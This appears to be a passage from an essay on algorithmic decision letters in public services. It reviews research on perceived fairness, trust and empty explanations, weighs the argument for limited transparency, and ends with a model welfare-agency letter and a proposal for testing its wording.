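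The outcome of a decision seems to affect perceived fairness more than the explanation does. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five styles of explanation. Explanations generally improved understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. In a 2020 experiment, Wang, Harper and Zhu found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this had a larger effect than telling them the algorithm was very biased against certain groups.

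If an agency surveys everyone it has written to, the results may therefore mainly reflect how many people it approved. To measure the effect of its letters, it would have to compare different letters among people it refused.

### Trust in public authorities

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested two kinds of openness separately. Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiment varied whether independent experts could inspect the algorithm's code and data (the meaning of "accessible" here, according to the review *State of the Evidence* by Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) and whether the authority explained the result. Explanations raised trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

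FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one replication of the experiment and classes the result as mixed. Fang and colleagues ran the replication in China in 2025. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access did too.

Where access to code does little for trust, that is still a weak argument for keeping the code secret. Civio wanted BOSCO's code to look for mistakes, and volunteers' reactions to a short text do not measure the value of such a check.

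*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) compares explanations with human oversight and the chance to contest a decision, in an experiment with 267 people about loan applications. Explanations made people more likely to feel adequately informed, while the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to overall fairness ratings, but neither strengthened the other's effect. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Oversight may still have an effect, but this result gives authorities little reason to expect that saying "a member of staff reviews every decision" will reassure people.

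### Explanations that say nothing

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier. When the person had 20 pages, that reason no longer helped. 24% agreed, the same as with no reason, compared with 42% when the person said they were in a rush.

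In a similar comparison in 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a program that recommended meals, with real explanations, empty ones or none. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. But the experiment was small and little was at stake, and the photocopier results suggest that people examine a reason more closely when agreeing is more inconvenient. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a welfare claimant would be satisfied with an empty letter.

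Studies of public services nevertheless give some cause for concern. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. Among 717 participants, explaining the procedure, the reasons or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions on how participants could get the result they wanted. The paper suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. The explanations tested had content, so the study doesn't show that empty ones work, but it suggests that trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

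In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. They added a non-technical explanation to a neutral description of six systems, including ones used in public services, finance and employment. People became slightly more willing to leave decisions to the systems, mainly because they felt more favourable towards them. Changes in their beliefs about the systems played a smaller part. Concerns about privacy remained.

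Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, and that this feeling can lead them to rely on it without good reason. A link labelled "How our system decides" could therefore have this effect even on people who never click on it.

### When an explanation should lower acceptance

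All these ratings measure perceived rather than normative legitimacy, and higher acceptance is not always an improvement. For example, if Rotterdam had told a woman that her score would have stayed below the threshold if she were a man, she should have become less willing to accept the investigation.

An empty explanation can score higher in a survey of acceptance than one that helps people tell good decisions from bad. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of people accept an unexplained refusal, whether or not it is sound. A reassuring but empty letter raises this to 75% for both sound and unsound refusals. With an informative letter, 75% accept sound refusals but only 30% accept unsound ones. If half the refusals are unsound, average acceptance is 75% for the empty letter and about 53% for the informative one.

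A useful experiment has to include decisions that people ought to reject. Dodge and colleagues did this in *Explaining Models* (2019), in which 160 people judged the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. For some defendants, the prediction would have been different if they had been of another race. Participants rated these predictions as less fair when a sensitivity explanation pointed this out, which showed that the explanation was working. More general descriptions of the model did much less to expose the problem.

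Explanations are less good at exposing indirect discrimination than direct discrimination. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models biased directly through a protected characteristic, such as gender, with models biased indirectly through a proxy, an input correlated with that characteristic. Explanations helped people detect direct bias but not indirect bias. They also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased recommendations. Telling participants about the bias and the correlation helped them recognise indirect bias and make fairer decisions. Someone whose decision letter cites her address can't know whom that criterion affects most, so the authority would have to publish that information.

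Low acceptance may also reflect a disagreement that no explanation can settle. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) discusses SyRI and argues that people can contest and distrust a decision even after it has been explained. The paper proposes ways to gain society's acceptance, such as involving affected groups in the design. That may help, but sometimes a government should respond to an objection by abandoning the system.

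Companies have a similar incentive to reassure people. *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, warns that customers who get no acceptable reason for a rejection tend to assume disrespect or prejudice, and some of them will be right.

### The case for limited transparency

de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, argue that authorities who want the public to see their decisions as legitimate should publish justifications and not the whole process. They divide the use of AI into three phases: setting goals, building the system and applying it. In each phase, the public would learn what the authority decided, on what grounds, and who is responsible. It would not normally see the deliberations, training data or source code.

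Full openness could backfire for several reasons. Officials who deliberate in public may avoid asking basic questions or changing their minds. Citizens may be unable to find what matters among so much material, or may suspect that the published code is not the code in use. They may also be disappointed to see how untidy real decision-making is.

A short justification avoids much of this. Officials who know they will have to defend their choice have a reason to think it through. Citizens can raise an alarm if the reasons look bad, without constantly watching the authority. Getting reasons may also make people feel respected and more willing to accept a decision against them. For example, a bank could tell a loan applicant how much collateral she needs and how often people with less have defaulted, and a clerk could take up her appeal if she thinks the refusal is unfair.

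One objection is that officials can make up respectable reasons after a decision, and nobody can tell without seeing the process. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, who call this window-dressing, reply that people may change their behaviour behind closed doors less than is often assumed. They cite research showing that lobbyists in the European Union have to present serious arguments even in private.

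This reply is not very convincing. A lobbyist has to persuade an official who can say no, whereas an agency writing to a claimant has already decided. The Robodebt proposal misled the Cabinet even though it could have rejected the proposal. If people also trust explanations regardless of their content, as Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest, citizens may not raise the alarm when they should.

The proposal is stronger if an independent auditor can compare the published reasons with the real process. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht mention this condition only briefly. They would still let auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms see more than the public does, and they assume that ways of holding officials to account already exist. Short justifications could work well for most people under this condition, but without it the policy lets officials reassure the public without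 being scrutinised. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht acknowledge that their analysis rests on many "assumptions and guesses". The later experiments support their view that explanations raise trust, but have not tested whether justifications keep officials honest.

### What online volunteers cannot show

A volunteer who reads about a refused loan in an experiment loses nothing, because she hasn't planned around the money. Binns and colleagues note that their participants faced no real consequences and could not ask for a review or appeal. The experiments can therefore show what people notice and say, but not how many refused claimants would appeal or whether they would win.

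The FCA trial probably made mistakes easier to find than they are in real life. Participants received a warning that the algorithm could be wrong, payment for correct answers, and an accurate profile alongside the letter. Robodebt's recipients had none of this help. People who sign up for online studies are also used to reading instructions on a screen, which a sick or frightened claimant may find much harder.

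The participants also come from a narrow range of countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and nearly all in Western democracies. The studies defined and measured fairness in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. None of the experiments described here followed real claimants through an appeal or tested letters written by a language model, and both are important gaps.

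An agency could learn more by randomly assigning people to receive different versions of the letter explaining its real decisions. It would count how many people in each group corrected a record or appealed, and how many of the appeals succeeded. The number of appeals alone would not be enough, because a confusing letter might also lead people to appeal. Every version would have to meet the legal minimum, since an agency shouldn't withhold required reasons for an experiment.

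### What to put in the letter

For the invented welfare agency, a letter based on this evidence might read as follows.

> We are going to check your benefit claim because a computer model gave you a risk score above the level at which we open a check. Nobody has decided that you did anything wrong. The model used two missed appointments (our records), three changes of address (city register) and four years on benefit (our records). We also have a record of your hospital stay in March, which the model did not use. If you had changed address twice instead of three times, we would not have opened this check. If any of this is wrong, or if we have left out something important, you can call Ms Jansen by 14 May. She can stop the check.

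The list of facts is the best-supported feature, since more than nine in ten people in the FCA trial noticed a wrong entry. It includes the hospital stay because people shown all the data were better at spotting what the algorithm had not used. The claimant might realise that the register had recorded her hospital stay as a move. The trial did not test a list that separates used from unused data. A long list could also hide the important items, so the agency should include only unused facts that might matter.

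The sentence about changing address twice is a sensitivity explanation, a type that participants in Binns and colleagues' comparison preferred to a description of a similar person. If it were given alone, a mistake could go unnoticed, as in the example of the mistyped income, so it should come after the facts. The agency also shouldn't present it as advice if the person can't act on it.

Ms Jansen is included because people saw a procedure as fairer when they could contest the result, and because a correction only helps if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. The FCA's test letters said the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a "valid, appropriate reason". Every group saw this warning, so the trial can't show whether it puts people off. Since claimants often can't tell what counts as a valid reason, an agency would do better to ask what is wrong or missing.

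The opening sentences separate what the model did from what people have decided, a distinction readers easily miss. The FCA's letters explained that the algorithm only helped staff find risky applications, but just 46% of those who saw all the data correctly answered a question about its role. Among those who also saw the rule, about 34% answered correctly.

Whether to state the exact rule depends on where it comes from. If the law sets an income limit, the claimant needs that limit to check the decision, as in Florida's Medicaid notices. If a model learned the rule from past cases, stating it may lead the claimant to check the arithmetic and not notice if the rule makes no sense. The agency could put such a rule on a second page, with its reasons for using it. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people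 who want to contest a decision also need to know why an authority built and introduced the system.

Before sending the letter, the agency should test different wordings on people like its claimants. For each wording, some test letters should contain a wrong fact or an unreasonable criterion, and some should contain neither. The agency should choose the wording that leads readers to object to the bad decisions and not the good ones, even if another wording makes them feel better informed.
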